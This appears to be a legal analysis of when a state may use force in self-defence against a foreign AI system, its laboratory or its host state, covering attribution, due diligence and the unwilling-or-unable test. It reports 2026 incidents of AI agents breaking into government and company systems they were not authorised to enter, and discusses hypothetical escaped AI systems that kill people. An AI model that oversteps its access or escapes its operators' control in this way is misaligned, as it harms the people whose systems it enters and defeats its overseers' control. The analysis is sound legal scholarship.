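The acting state would have its clearest claim to self-defence if the AI system's behaviour counted in law as the host state's own conduct. Good evidence that the system is dangerous does not show that the host state is responsible for it. Responsibility matters because a missile aimed at a company's data centre also strikes the host state's territory, and the government there may have had nothing to do with the system. Whether the acting state may use force against a private company, or against an AI system that acts for nobody, is a separate question.

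### How conduct becomes a state's own

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the rules on attribution. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The conduct may be an action or an omission, but it must involve a person or group, because a state cannot act by itself. An adviser should therefore start by asking who decided to deploy the AI system, who was supposed to supervise it, and who could have switched it off.

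Attribution is easiest under Article 4, which covers state organs such as ministries and armies. If a state organ deploys an autonomous cyber weapon, the state is responsible for what the weapon does, whether a person or the system carried out the individual action, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and ties the state's responsibility to the decision to authorise the system.

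Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state answers for an organ acting in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. Spain gave a practical reason for this rule in 1898, when it pointed out that there would usually be no way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The victim of a military AI system would have the same difficulty, since the government that deployed it would hold the logs.

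Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that guards prisoners. If a railway company has police powers, the state is responsible for how the company uses those powers but not for the company's ticket sales. The state can be responsible even if it does not control the body's decisions. The International Law Commission describes this category as narrow, and an activity does not qualify just because the law permits it as part of the general regulation of the community.

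Private people can also act for a state under Article 8, if they follow its instructions or are under its direction or control.

Finally, a state can acknowledge and adopt private conduct as its own under Article 11. The usual example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in November 1979. The International Court of Justice held that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to maintain it. Merely defending its AI industry after an accident would not mean a government had adopted the conduct, but protecting a rogue system because it found the attacks useful might.

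### Contracts, subsidies and nationalisation

Governments already fund, regulate and buy from AI companies, so a claimant can usually point to some connection between the host state and the laboratory. The table shows what each connection would mean for the state's responsibility if the laboratory's system unexpectedly escaped and did harm abroad.

| The host state's connection with the laboratory | Is the harm the state's own conduct? |
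|---|---|
| It licenses the laboratory | No |
| It subsidises the laboratory | No |
| It owns some or all of the shares | Not for that reason alone |
| It has hired the laboratory to build a system | Only if it instructed, directed or controlled the harmful operation |
| Its law gives the laboratory a public function, such as defending government networks | Yes, if the system was performing that function |
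| It has made the laboratory part of a ministry or the army | Yes, even if the laboratory broke its orders |

The hardest cases involve contractors. Suppose a defence ministry hires a company to build an AI system that finds weaknesses in foreign networks. If the ministry tells the company to break into a particular network, the intrusion is the state's act. But if the system escapes during testing and shuts down a hospital abroad, it does so without anyone's instruction. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions is generally not responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully.

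The result changes if the government absorbs the laboratory into the ministry, because Article 7 then applies and the state can no longer avoid responsibility by showing that staff ignored its safety rules. A government might take over an AI project to make it safer, but doing so would also remove one of the main obstacles to another state's claim of self-defence. Buying shares in the laboratory would not have this effect, because the Commission does not treat ownership as decisive.

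### Effective control

The case of the contras shows how demanding Article 8 is. The United States funded and armed them and helped to select their targets and plan their operations. According to a former contra leader, the CIA chose or approved the leaders of the main group. The CIA also supplied a manual that advised fighters on how to "neutralize" judges and officials. The International Court of Justice still refused to attribute the contras' killings and kidnappings to the United States, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place (paragraph 115). The Court held the United States responsible only for its own conduct towards Nicaragua and left the contras responsible for their own acts.

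In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test, under which a state's overall control of an armed group is enough. The Commission's commentary adopts the stricter standard, as *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes, and the International Court of Justice confirmed it in 2007. The looser test would hardly help to attribute an AI company's acts to a state, because the tribunal meant it for groups organised like an army. For the acts of other private actors, the tribunal required specific instructions or later approval from the state.

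Losing control of an AI system makes the disaster worse, but it also weakens the case for attributing the system's conduct to a state under Article 8. It is hard to see how a state could have effective control of a system that nobody controls. If the company's engineers can no longer stop or correct it, a ministry that only supervised them cannot either. Article 8 also refers to "a person or group of persons", and a computer program is neither on any ordinary reading.

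A claimant should look for an earlier human decision instead. If a ministry ordered the company to start a training run, starting the run was the state's conduct, and the escape may be one of its consequences. The dispute is then about causation, and Buchan's foreseeability test could help the claimant. If the company started the run for its own commercial reasons, the claimant has no such decision to rely on. For the same reason, losing control of an AI system does not protect a state that uses it in its own army. Under Article 4 the state answers because its officers deployed the system, whether or not they could still control it.

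### Substantial involvement in an armed attack

The law on armed attacks has a separate rule for states that act through others. The Court took its rule on armed bands from the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. That definition also covers a state's "substantial involvement therein", which suggests that a state can be behind an armed attack without effective control of every operation.

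The Court left little room for that possibility when it excluded arms supplies and logistical support (paragraph 195). In his dissent, Judge Jennings agreed that supplying arms alone was not an armed attack, but thought it could be an important part of one if the state was also involved in other ways.

Neither view fits an ordinary AI project. A company that trains a model is not an armed band, and a government that subsidises it has not sent anyone to attack another country. A claimant may try to extend the phrase to a government that knows about a danger and lets it continue, but such a government may well have broken a different rule.

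### The duty to prevent harm

Under the duty of due diligence, states must take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm to other states from their territory. One source of this duty is a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail in Canada, whose sulphur dioxide fumes damaged land across the border in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to limit its emissions.

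The tribunal said that Canada was responsible for the smelter's conduct, and explained that Canada had a duty to see that this conduct met Canada's own obligations. That is a duty to regulate, and it did not make the smelter an organ of the Canadian state. A claimant may still quote the statement about responsibility, because it sounds like attribution.

In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the Court applied a similar duty to violence. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. It held Albania responsible because it had not warned approaching ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

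The host state's knowledge is often the hardest thing to prove. The Court held in 1949, and repeated in the Nicaragua case, that control of territory does not by itself show that a state knew, or should have known, of unlawful acts there (paragraph 155). El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had together failed to stop the alleged arms traffic from Nicaragua, so the judges thought it unreasonable to demand more diligence from Nicaragua alone (paragraph 157). They also noted that the United States had refused to give Nicaragua the details it needed to act. A state that fears a foreign AI system should therefore give the host state as much of its evidence as it can, because withholding evidence, even to protect a source, lets the host state say that it did not know.

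The Court developed the duty further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that states must use stringent due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. A state may breach its obligations by failing to regulate companies' emissions, or even by granting licences or subsidies for fossil fuels. The wrongful act is then the state's own lack of diligence, while the emissions remain the companies' conduct.

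This reasoning helps a government worried about a training run in another state. A licence or subsidy does not make the company's conduct attributable to the host state, but granting one without asking about safety may itself be a breach. The worried government could demand a risk assessment and consultations before the run ends. However, the opinion concerns the environment, and states disagree about how far due diligence binds them in other fields. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that customary law yet imposes a specific duty of this kind for cyber operations.

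Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They derive this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when harm may be irreversible. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and legal status, so the argument is as much about what the law should be as about what it is. The duty would also bind every state that hosts advanced AI, quite possibly including the acting state. Druzin and colleagues call for regulation, which falls far short of a right to bomb states that fail to regulate.

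### Why a breach of the duty is not an attack

A state that fails to prevent harm has broken its own obligation, but that does not mean it committed the harmful act. In 2007 the Court ruled on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. It held that Serbia had not committed the genocide, because Serbia did not have effective control of the operation. It also held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers and did not use it. The Court kept these two findings separate even for genocide, so it is unlikely to hold that a state committed the harm a company caused just because the state regulated that company badly.

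Corfu Channel is closer to the question of force. Albania's failure to warn of mines in its waters cost many lives, and Britain responded by sending warships to sweep the mines. The Court awarded Britain about £844,000 in compensation for Albania's breach, but it condemned the minesweeping because the breach did not entitle Britain to deal with the danger itself.

Even reparation is uncertain. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because it could not show with enough certainty that Serbia would have succeeded if it had tried. The victim of an AI accident would have to prove that reasonable regulation would have stopped the system, which may be difficult if the company's own engineers do not know why it escaped.

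Countermeasures require a prior unlawful act, which Corn and Jensen usually found missing. A proven failure of due diligence by the host state would supply one. The acting state could then take proportionate, non-forcible steps, such as interfering with a company's computers, to make the host state meet its obligations.

### Treating toleration as involvement

A claimant may object that this leaves a serious gap. Suppose a host state knows that a system on its territory is killing people abroad, could stop it in an hour, and chooses not to. To the victim, this government differs little from one that launched the system. The claimant could argue that knowing toleration is a form of substantial involvement, and therefore part of an armed attack.

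UN practice offers some support for this. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must not acquiesce in organised activities on their territory that aim at violent civil strife or terrorism elsewhere, and it treated this duty as part of the ban on force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States told the Security Council that the Taliban had made them possible by letting al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base. Few governments objected at the time to the American invasion that followed.

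The Court's decisions support the opposite view. If supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, leaving a company alone can hardly be one. The 1974 definition of aggression does not mention acquiescence, although the Assembly had used the word four years earlier. In 2005 the Court found that Congo had not sent the rebels who attacked Uganda from Congolese territory, and rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence. It also held that a government's failure to act against rebels in a remote border area did not amount to tolerating them.

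Another weakness in the comparison with al-Qaeda is that the Taliban were sheltering people who wanted to attack, whereas a host state that tolerates a risky training run knows only about a risk, and may not believe in it. If tolerating a risk were enough, a state could treat a neighbour's poorly run virus laboratory or ageing nuclear reactor as an armed attack.

The argument is much stronger once an attack is under way and the victim has told the host state about it. By then the harm is real and, as with a state's own malfunctioning system, the host state's continued inaction is a choice. A government making this argument would still have to accept that it is asking to extend the law, but the extension would be fairly small, especially if the host state also blocked others from stopping the system. Covering the feared training run would require an extension so large that almost any dangerous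 industry could fall under it.

### The AI intrusions of 2026

Governments first had real occasion to consider these questions in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into computers that their developers had not meant them to enter. The best documented case is described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. According to the article, an agent of the American company OpenAI was researching medical spending on 19 June. When it could not get the data it was looking for from another agency's website, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

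OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice.

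Australia's demands concerned OpenAI and Australian law. An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian security agencies had not noticed the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles stressed that the agent's action was unintended. He also called its impact "relatively minor" because the agent had accessed aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

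On 29 September OpenAI apologised and promised money for cyber defences and a task force for Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) adds that Australia was reviewing whether AI companies should have to report such breaches. The company now said its model had retrieved credentials from the portal, though its email of 10 September had reported no evidence of this. A government that must decide quickly how to respond to a foreign AI system should expect the developer's first account to be incomplete.

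Nobody in the Australian government seems to have blamed the United States as a state for the breach. Officials directed their public complaints at OpenAI, and none described the breach as an American operation. The United States was itself a target. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website.

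The other cases involved mostly private victims. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which became public in July. In the spring, a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it as a noticeboard for other agents. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed four incidents between July and September. In the first three, its model had broken into companies' systems. Tsvetelina van Benthem lists these cases in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). She observes that they have so far involved relations between companies, or between companies and governments, but that relations between states could be next. For example, a state's defensive AI model could mount an operation against another country without its operators' knowledge.

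These reactions fit the ordinary rules on attribution. Australia treated an American company's agent as the company's responsibility, even though the agent had entered a government system. But the reactions are weak evidence about Article 51. The intrusions killed nobody and caused no physical damage, so no victim could plausibly have claimed an armed attack. Australia is also a close ally of the United States and had little reason to start a legal dispute over statistics. Its restraint does not show what it would say if a foreign company's agent shut down its hospitals.

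Australia did not publicly accuse the United States of a failure of due diligence either. If Australian agencies took almost three months to notice an intrusion into their own portal, it would be hard to argue that Washington should have noticed it first. The next victim may have a better case, because after so many public incidents a host state can no longer easily say that it could not have foreseen an AI agent breaking out of a company's tests. Other governments may also expect it to have rules on containment and prompt notice.

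### Applying the rules to the scenarios

The escaped system has no connection to a state organ, a public function or a government instruction. The 400 deaths are therefore not attributable to the company's home state, and still less to the 12 states where the system runs on rented machines. Those governments may not know the machines are on their territory until someone informs them.

The acting state should tell the host states at once where the machines are and what evidence connects them with the power failure. Each host state then has a duty to take reasonable steps, such as ordering the rental companies to disconnect the machines. If a host state refuses, the acting state could delete the copies there as a countermeasure, provided that deletion is not a use of force. The company's home state may also owe reparation if it had allowed such systems to run without any serious safety requirements.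 None of this makes any of these states the author of an armed attack, except on the disputed view that knowing toleration is enough, and that view would apply only to a state that refused to help.

Attribution is easy for the malfunctioning military system. An organ of the host state deployed it, so the host state answers for the disruption of air traffic control and the 60 deaths, even though no official chose the target and the system broke its instructions. The result would probably be the same if the army had hired a company to run the system, because defending a state against foreign cyberattacks is a public function under Article 5. The injured state can then focus on the disputes about intention, gravity and necessity.

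The host state might still plead *force majeure*. Article 23 excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with its obligation, unless the state's own conduct caused the situation or it had accepted the risk. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that the excuse should not cover violations by autonomous weapons. She cites a French warship that accidentally killed an American on a passing ship during firing practice in 1906. France had to pay because it had been negligent.

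Albader writes about wartime rules, but the wording of Article 23 creates the same problem in peacetime. A government that connects an autonomous system to foreign networks has usually accepted the risk that the system will malfunction. The plea might succeed if an unprecedented outside attack had taken over a well-tested system and locked its operators out. Even then, it would cover only the period in which the operators could not stop the system. If they could have cut its power after ten minutes but waited two days, the plea would not cover the attack after those first ten minutes.

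## Acting against a private laboratory in a state that will not or cannot stop it

The acting state does not have to prove that the host state attacked it if it can show that the laboratory did. Since 2001, many governments have used a similar argument to justify bombing armed groups in countries whose governments had not directed the groups' attacks. To use this argument against an AI laboratory, the acting state has to establish that a private body can commit an armed attack, that the laboratory has committed one, and that the host state will not or cannot stop the laboratory.

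### Whether an armed attack can come from a private group

Article 51 requires an armed attack "against a Member of the United Nations" but does not name the attacker. Article 2(4), by contrast, binds member states in their dealings with other states. The American law professor Sean Murphy relies on this difference to argue that the attacker need not be a state. Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, agrees, because she thinks Article 51 is meant to let states respond to attacks that seriously endanger their security. Other scholars believe the Charter's drafters had only states in mind, or count an attack by a private group as an armed attack only if a state is legally responsible for it. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, cite a commentary on the Charter in which Georg Nolte, now a judge of the International Court of Justice, and Albrecht Randelzhofer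 argue that attacks by non-state groups are not armed attacks under Article 51.

In 2004 the International Court of Justice came close to settling whether an armed attack must come from a state. Israel had told the General Assembly that the barrier it was building, much of it inside the occupied West Bank, was self-defence against terrorism. In its advisory opinion on the wall, the Court described Article 51 as covering an "armed attack by one State against another State" (paragraph 139). It concluded that Article 51 had no relevance because Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks, and because the threat came from territory under Israel's own control. The second reason makes the opinion weaker authority for a general rule that the attacker must be a state than the quoted phrase suggests.

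Three judges criticised this part of the opinion. Rosalyn Higgins wrote that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits self-defence to attacks by states. She traced the limit to the Nicaragua judgment and accepted it, with reservations, as existing law. Pieter Kooijmans thought the Court's statement was correct but beside the point, because Israel had relied on two Security Council resolutions and the Court had ignored what was new in them. According to *Save in the Common Interest* (Stahn, 2025), Thomas Buergenthal also thought the Court had not properly engaged with developments since 2001.

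The Council adopted Resolution 1368 the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Resolution 1373 later that month. Both recognised the right of individual or collective self-defence, and neither attributed the attacks to a state. Kooijmans called this "completely new", since the general view for more than 50 years had been that an armed attack must come from a state. But the resolutions are of limited use to someone who fears an AI accident, because the Council was responding to a planned mass murder and nobody had to ask whether there had been an attack in the ordinary sense of the word.

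A year after the wall opinion, the Court avoided the question again in the case between Congo and Uganda. It rejected Uganda's plea because a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces, had carried out the attacks and there was no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005). The Court added that it did not need to decide whether the law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces (paragraph 147). Kooijmans and Bruno Simma regretted that the Court left this undecided, and both thought it unreasonable to deny a victim the right to self-defence merely because its attacker was not a state.

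State practice since 2001 mostly supports the two judges. Turkey, Israel, Russia, Colombia, Kenya and Egypt have all claimed self-defence against armed groups abroad, and Stahn observes that states now more commonly accept such a right. The Institut de Droit International, a respected association of scholars, resolved in 2007 that Article 51 applies "as a matter of principle" to armed attacks by non-state actors, as the journal JUSTICE notes. An adviser can therefore treat the right as defensible, but should add that the Court has never upheld a claim based on it.

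Some states accept the right only against groups that resemble a state. Stahn reports that Germany has required a group to be a *de facto* regime and that France has spoken of a "quasi-State". The armed group Islamic State (ISIS) met this description in 2014, when it governed large parts of Syria and Iraq. An AI company does not govern any territory, though it may be richer than many governments, so on this view it could hardly count as an attacker.

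### Where the test comes from

A victim of an armed attack by a private group will usually have to strike back on the territory of a state that has not attacked it. The unwilling or unable test is meant to deal with this problem. Before using force without the host state's consent, the victim must find out whether that state is willing and able to stop the group. If it is, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. If it is not, supporters of the test say that the victim may use necessary and proportionate force against the group.

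Deeks traces the test to the law of neutrality. A neutral state had to keep the warring sides from using its territory, and if it would not or could not, the side that suffered could act there itself. In 1940, Britain asked Norway to investigate the *Altmark*, a German ship in Norwegian waters, before British sailors boarded it and freed the prisoners aboard. Governments later applied the same idea to rebels and terrorists. Deeks lists 39 cases over nearly two centuries in which a state used force on another's territory without consent, in response to attacks for which a private group or a third state was mainly or entirely responsible.

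Some dispute that this history makes the test customary law. Deeks acknowledges that she found no case in which states clearly said that the law required them to apply it. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) criticises scholars who state the test as established law and cite only her article. The criticism is serious because a government that asks another to arrest rebels before bombing them itself may be acting out of prudence rather than legal obligation.

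### What the victim should examine

Governments had rarely explained what makes a host state unwilling or unable, so Deeks proposed six factors, which she took mainly from the reasons that victim states had given for using force:

1. The victim should seek the host state's consent or cooperation before it considers acting alone.
2. It should assess the threat, including the group's size and sophistication and how soon it may attack again.
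3. It should ask the host state to deal with the threat and give it a reasonable time to respond.
4. It should reasonably assess the host state's control over the area and the capacity of its army or police.
5. It should reasonably assess any plan that the host state proposes.
6. It should consider how the host state has responded to earlier requests.

Deeks admits that the factors are somewhat biased towards states able and willing to use force abroad, because she took them from those states' explanations. But they still restrict the victim state considerably. It may skip the request to the host state only if it has strong reason to think that asking would be futile or would damage its ability to defend itself, for instance because officials would warn the group. The 2011 American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan is the obvious example. The host state's plan does not have to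 be certain to succeed completely. If the victim state doubts that the plan is good enough, Deeks says it should go along with the plan and reconsider if it fails.

In 2002 Russia bombed Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, arguing that Chechen rebels were operating from there and that Georgia could not control the area. The United States criticised the bombing even though it uses the "unwilling or unable" test itself. It had recently begun to train and equip Georgian troops to control the area, and Deeks suggests that other states may have thought Russia was ignoring Georgia's progress. A host state that is getting better at controlling a danger therefore has a good answer to the charge that it cannot control it.

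### Which states accept the test

The test became much more prominent when a coalition led by the United States bombed ISIS in Syria. Iraq had asked for help against the group, but Syria had not agreed to strikes on its territory. On 23 September 2014 the American ambassador, Samantha Power, wrote to the Security Council that a state may defend itself against attacks from another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory" by the attackers.

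*Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, by Deeks and a colleague, reports that a growing number of states accept force on this basis. The table gives the positions Stahn reports.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Force can be lawful if the host state is either unwilling or unable | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States |
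| Force can be lawful at least where the host state has no authority or effective control | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Norway |
| The test widens the exceptions to the ban on force, or is not customary law | Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico, Sri Lanka, Venezuela |
| Counter-terrorism operations abroad need the host state's consent | China |

Belgium and Denmark appear twice, which shows how hard it is to classify what governments say. *Unable or Unwilling* (Ruys 2019), a presentation to military legal advisers, mentions disputes about both countries and about Germany. Ruys thinks that counting supporters and opponents partly misses the point, and that it matters more that states have come to accept self-defence against private groups even when the host state was not involved. He adds that such self-defence doesn't require the host state to have done anything wrong, and compares it to the plea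 of necessity. But the count matters to a government that wants to rely on the test, because custom depends on general practice and nine states are few.

The Security Council has not settled the disagreement. In Resolution 2249 (2015), it called on states to take "all necessary measures" against ISIS in the territory the group controlled in Syria and Iraq. But it did not mention Article 51 or formally authorise force, and it required the measures to comply with international law. Stahn concludes that supporters and critics of the test could both keep their positions.

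On 24 February 2021 Mexico called an informal meeting of the Council's members on the question, and 33 other states spoke. They included all nine states in the first row of the table, as well as Brazil, China, Ecuador and Sri Lanka. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico* (de la Fuente, 2021) reports that some governments relied on the test, while others insisted on the host state's consent or the Council's authorisation, and that there was "as yet, no common view". Mexico argued a position in the debate as well as chairing it, but nothing in the voting or practice of states contradicts that conclusion. *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (Just Security, 2021) notes that the United States bombed facilities in Syria used by Iraqi militias the day after the meeting.

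Nearly 160 UN members did not speak at the meeting. One of the main disputes is whether their silence counts as consent, and most of the members that spoke thought it should not. In a 2025 position paper, Mexico argued that many governments have no real chance to object because the Council handles Article 51 reports with so little transparency. This objection seems fair, and a state that bombed an AI laboratory and heard few protests should not assume that other states had accepted its legal theory.

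### The Israeli strike in Doha

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft attacked a Hamas office in Doha, the capital of Qatar, and killed five members of the group and a Qatari security officer. *Israel, Qatar, and the Limits of Self-Defense* (Kutty, 2025) reports that Qatari and American officials were meeting a few hundred metres away to discuss a ceasefire in Gaza. Israel argued that the Hamas leaders were responsible for the massacre of 7 October 2023 and that the group's campaign against Israel was continuing.

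Unlike most targets of such strikes, Hamas had committed a large attack. Qatar had full control of its capital, so the dispute was about whether it was unwilling to act, rather than unable. Kutty argues that it was not unwilling. Qatar had openly hosted Hamas's office since 2012, with the tacit consent of Israel and the United States, so that governments could negotiate with the group. There was no evidence that Hamas's leaders were directing imminent attacks from Doha, and Israel could have asked Qatar to act against them.

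The political reaction was unusually strong. All 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike in a statement that did not name Israel. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu later apologised to Qatar. Kutty is a firm critic of the strike. Governments also had strong political reasons to protect a mediator, so their reaction does not prove that they shared his legal analysis. But it suggests that a host state is not "unwilling" merely because it deals with a dangerous organisation through talks when the victim would prefer force.

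### The test needs an attack

The test helps a victim state decide where and when it may respond to an armed attack. Even a government that fully accepts the test must still show that an attack has occurred or is imminent. Deeks explicitly assumes that the group has already committed an attack grave enough to justify self-defence if a state had carried it out, and that it is ready to attack again. She asks whether force in the host state is necessary only after making those assumptions.

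A company that trains a dangerous AI system carelessly, or in the sincere belief that its work is safe, has not attacked anyone. Deeks defines a non-state actor broadly, as any private body or individual with the capacity to carry out armed attacks. A company whose models can break into power grids may well have that capacity, but so does a manufacturer of explosives, so the question is whether the company has used it or is about to.

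The result would be different if the company's directors ordered their system to shut down another country's power grid and hundreds of people died. A government that accepts self-defence against non-state actors could then treat the company much like a terrorist group. The case is harder if the system escapes by accident and the directors, after learning that it is killing people, leave it running because shutting it down would be expensive. Their inaction is then deliberate, and the company has arguably become an attacker. The company in the feared training run has done nothing comparable, so the acting state's claim fails whether or not the host state is willing to stop the run. Even if the host state breaches its duty of due diligence by letting the run continue, that breach does not make up for the absence of an attack.

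### When a host state is unwilling

Even if the training run counted as an imminent armed attack by the laboratory, the acting state would still have to apply the "unwilling or unable" test to a government that probably disagrees with it about the danger. The host state might be regulating the laboratory, disputing the risk or promoting the project.

A host state that regulates the laboratory is the least likely to be unwilling. It may have licensed the run, sent inspectors and required the company to stop if the system shows certain abilities. The acting state may think these rules are too weak, but Deeks would have it accept a reasonable plan despite its doubts. Stahn warns about this kind of disagreement, in which a victim could call a host state unwilling because the host prefers non-military means or has refused foreign help. The acting state would have a better case if the host did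 not enforce its rules, for example if the company had passed a stop threshold twice and nobody had intervened.

The test works badly if the host state disputes the danger. When a group has been firing rockets across a border, the two governments may disagree about whether the local police can stop it, but both know the rockets exist. With the training run, they disagree about whether there is anything to stop. The host state might accept the company's estimate of 0.1% after a serious review and still be willing to act against a danger it believed in. Treating honest disagreement as unwillingness would force a host state to accept the acting state's forecast or lose the protection of its territory.

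The acting state can improve its position by sharing its evidence with the host state. Deeks regards a request as a way to learn how the host state will respond, and a host state that refuses to read a detailed technical warning looks less willing than one that answers it. A warning might let the company copy the unfinished system to a secret site, but the exception for cases where asking would do harm is narrow, and the host state probably already knows that foreign governments are worried. An acting state that never asked would struggle to show that the host state was unwilling.

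A host state that promotes the project and rejects any limits on it comes closest to being unwilling in the ordinary sense. It may have supplied land and electricity, offered tax breaks and announced that it intends to win the race to superintelligence. But many governments promote their AI industries, which is different from sheltering people who are planning murder. If the promotion went so far that the laboratory became part of the state, the acting state would no longer need the "unwilling or unable" test, because it could argue that the host state itself was responsible for any attack.

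### When a host state is unable

The "unable" part of the test was developed for places that governments do not control. In 1970 the United States justified its attacks in Cambodia partly by saying that North Vietnamese forces had driven Cambodian officials out of the border area. In 1996 Turkey told the UN that Iraq could not exercise authority in its own north. A company's data centre, by contrast, usually depends on a licence, a power line and staff who obey the local courts, so almost any functioning government can close it within a day.

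The host state's ability is better judged by whether it can stop the run, and in most cases it obviously can. A claimant could argue instead that the state is unable because it cannot make the system safe, but that test is too broad. If nobody can reliably predict what a new system will do, no government can guarantee its safety, and every state that hosts advanced AI is "unable", probably including the acting state.

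In *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), Isabelle Terranova examines how AI might affect this part of the test, focusing on terrorists and other private groups that deliberately use AI as a weapon. She predicts that AI will let such groups attack with fewer people and less money, and that defences will not keep up. Poor states would then often be unable to stop attacks from their territory, and under the present test stronger states could repeatedly use force there. She recommends dropping the word "unable" from the test, encouraging states to show greater ability, regulating AI more strictly and investing in defences against it. She thinks the first of these best balances sovereignty and self-defence.

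Her article does not support a strike on a careless laboratory, because the groups she describes are attackers in the usual sense. If anything, her proposal would make such a strike harder to justify, since a host state that was trying and failing to control an AI system would keep its protection. Deeks objected to a similar rule, under which the victim could act only if the host state had failed to exercise due diligence, because a victim would have to endure attacks as long as a weak host state was doing its best. Deeks expects states to ignore any rule that leaves them so exposed. Both positions have merit, and choosing between them depends on whether one worries more about weak states that suffer foreign strikes or about victims that cannot stop an attack.

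### Who decides what is adequate

The most practical difficulty is that the state that wants to use force also judges whether the host state is unwilling or unable to act. Deeks accepts that a victim with no time to wait for the Security Council must make the first decision itself, and that other governments will assess that decision afterwards. She asks what a reasonable state would do, but she also quotes Matthew Waxman, another American scholar, who doubts that states have enough in common for a single standard of reasonableness. Daniel Bethlehem's 2012 principles refer to a host state's failure or refusal to agree to "a reasonable and effective plan of action". Stahn objects that leaving this judgment to the victim invites abuse.

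Governments can roughly judge efforts against terrorism by whether attacks continue, but they have no comparable measure for a training run that has not hurt anyone. One expert might accept outside testing and a promise to halt if the results are bad, while another might accept only an end to the project. If the acting state may choose the standard, it can always choose one that the host state fails.

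An independent assessment would help. Deeks mentions a proposal by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane for impartial bodies to review a state's justification after it has used force in anticipation of an attack. For an AI laboratory, inspection before a strike would be far more useful, because the strike would destroy much of the evidence. The two governments could ask experts from other countries to examine the company's safety tests and report within, say, 30 days. If the host state refused to admit inspectors, the acting state would have some objective evidence of unwillingness. If the experts thought the controls adequate, a strike would be very hard to describe as necessary.

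The escaped system is running on rented machines in 12 states. Once people have died, the acting state must apply the test to each state separately. If ten states disconnect the machines within hours of a request, force against them would be unnecessary. If another refuses, it might count as unwilling. If the last cannot find the machines because the rental company has given a false address, it might count as unable, although the acting state should first offer it technical help. Even in those two states, force would have to be aimed at the machines, since Stahn stresses that the test gives no general right to attack the host state's institutions. He also thinks the acting state should pay for collateral damage.

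The acting state would still have to identify the attacker. The rental businesses did not know what was running on their computers, and the company that built the system lost control of it without meaning to hurt anyone. Neither is plausibly the attacker, unless the company later chose to let the killing continue. Otherwise, the acting state would have to argue that the AI system itself was the attacker.

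## Whether the AI system itself could be the attacker

No government seems ever to have claimed self-defence against a machine that was not acting on anyone's behalf. A lawyer could classify an AI system that kills many people as a weapon, in which case the attacker is whoever uses it. They could also treat it as a non-state actor attacking on its own behalf, although that term normally covers people, groups and companies, or as a hazard, like a flood, in which case there is no attacker. The classification determines whether Article 51 applies and whose territory the state responding in self-defence may strike.

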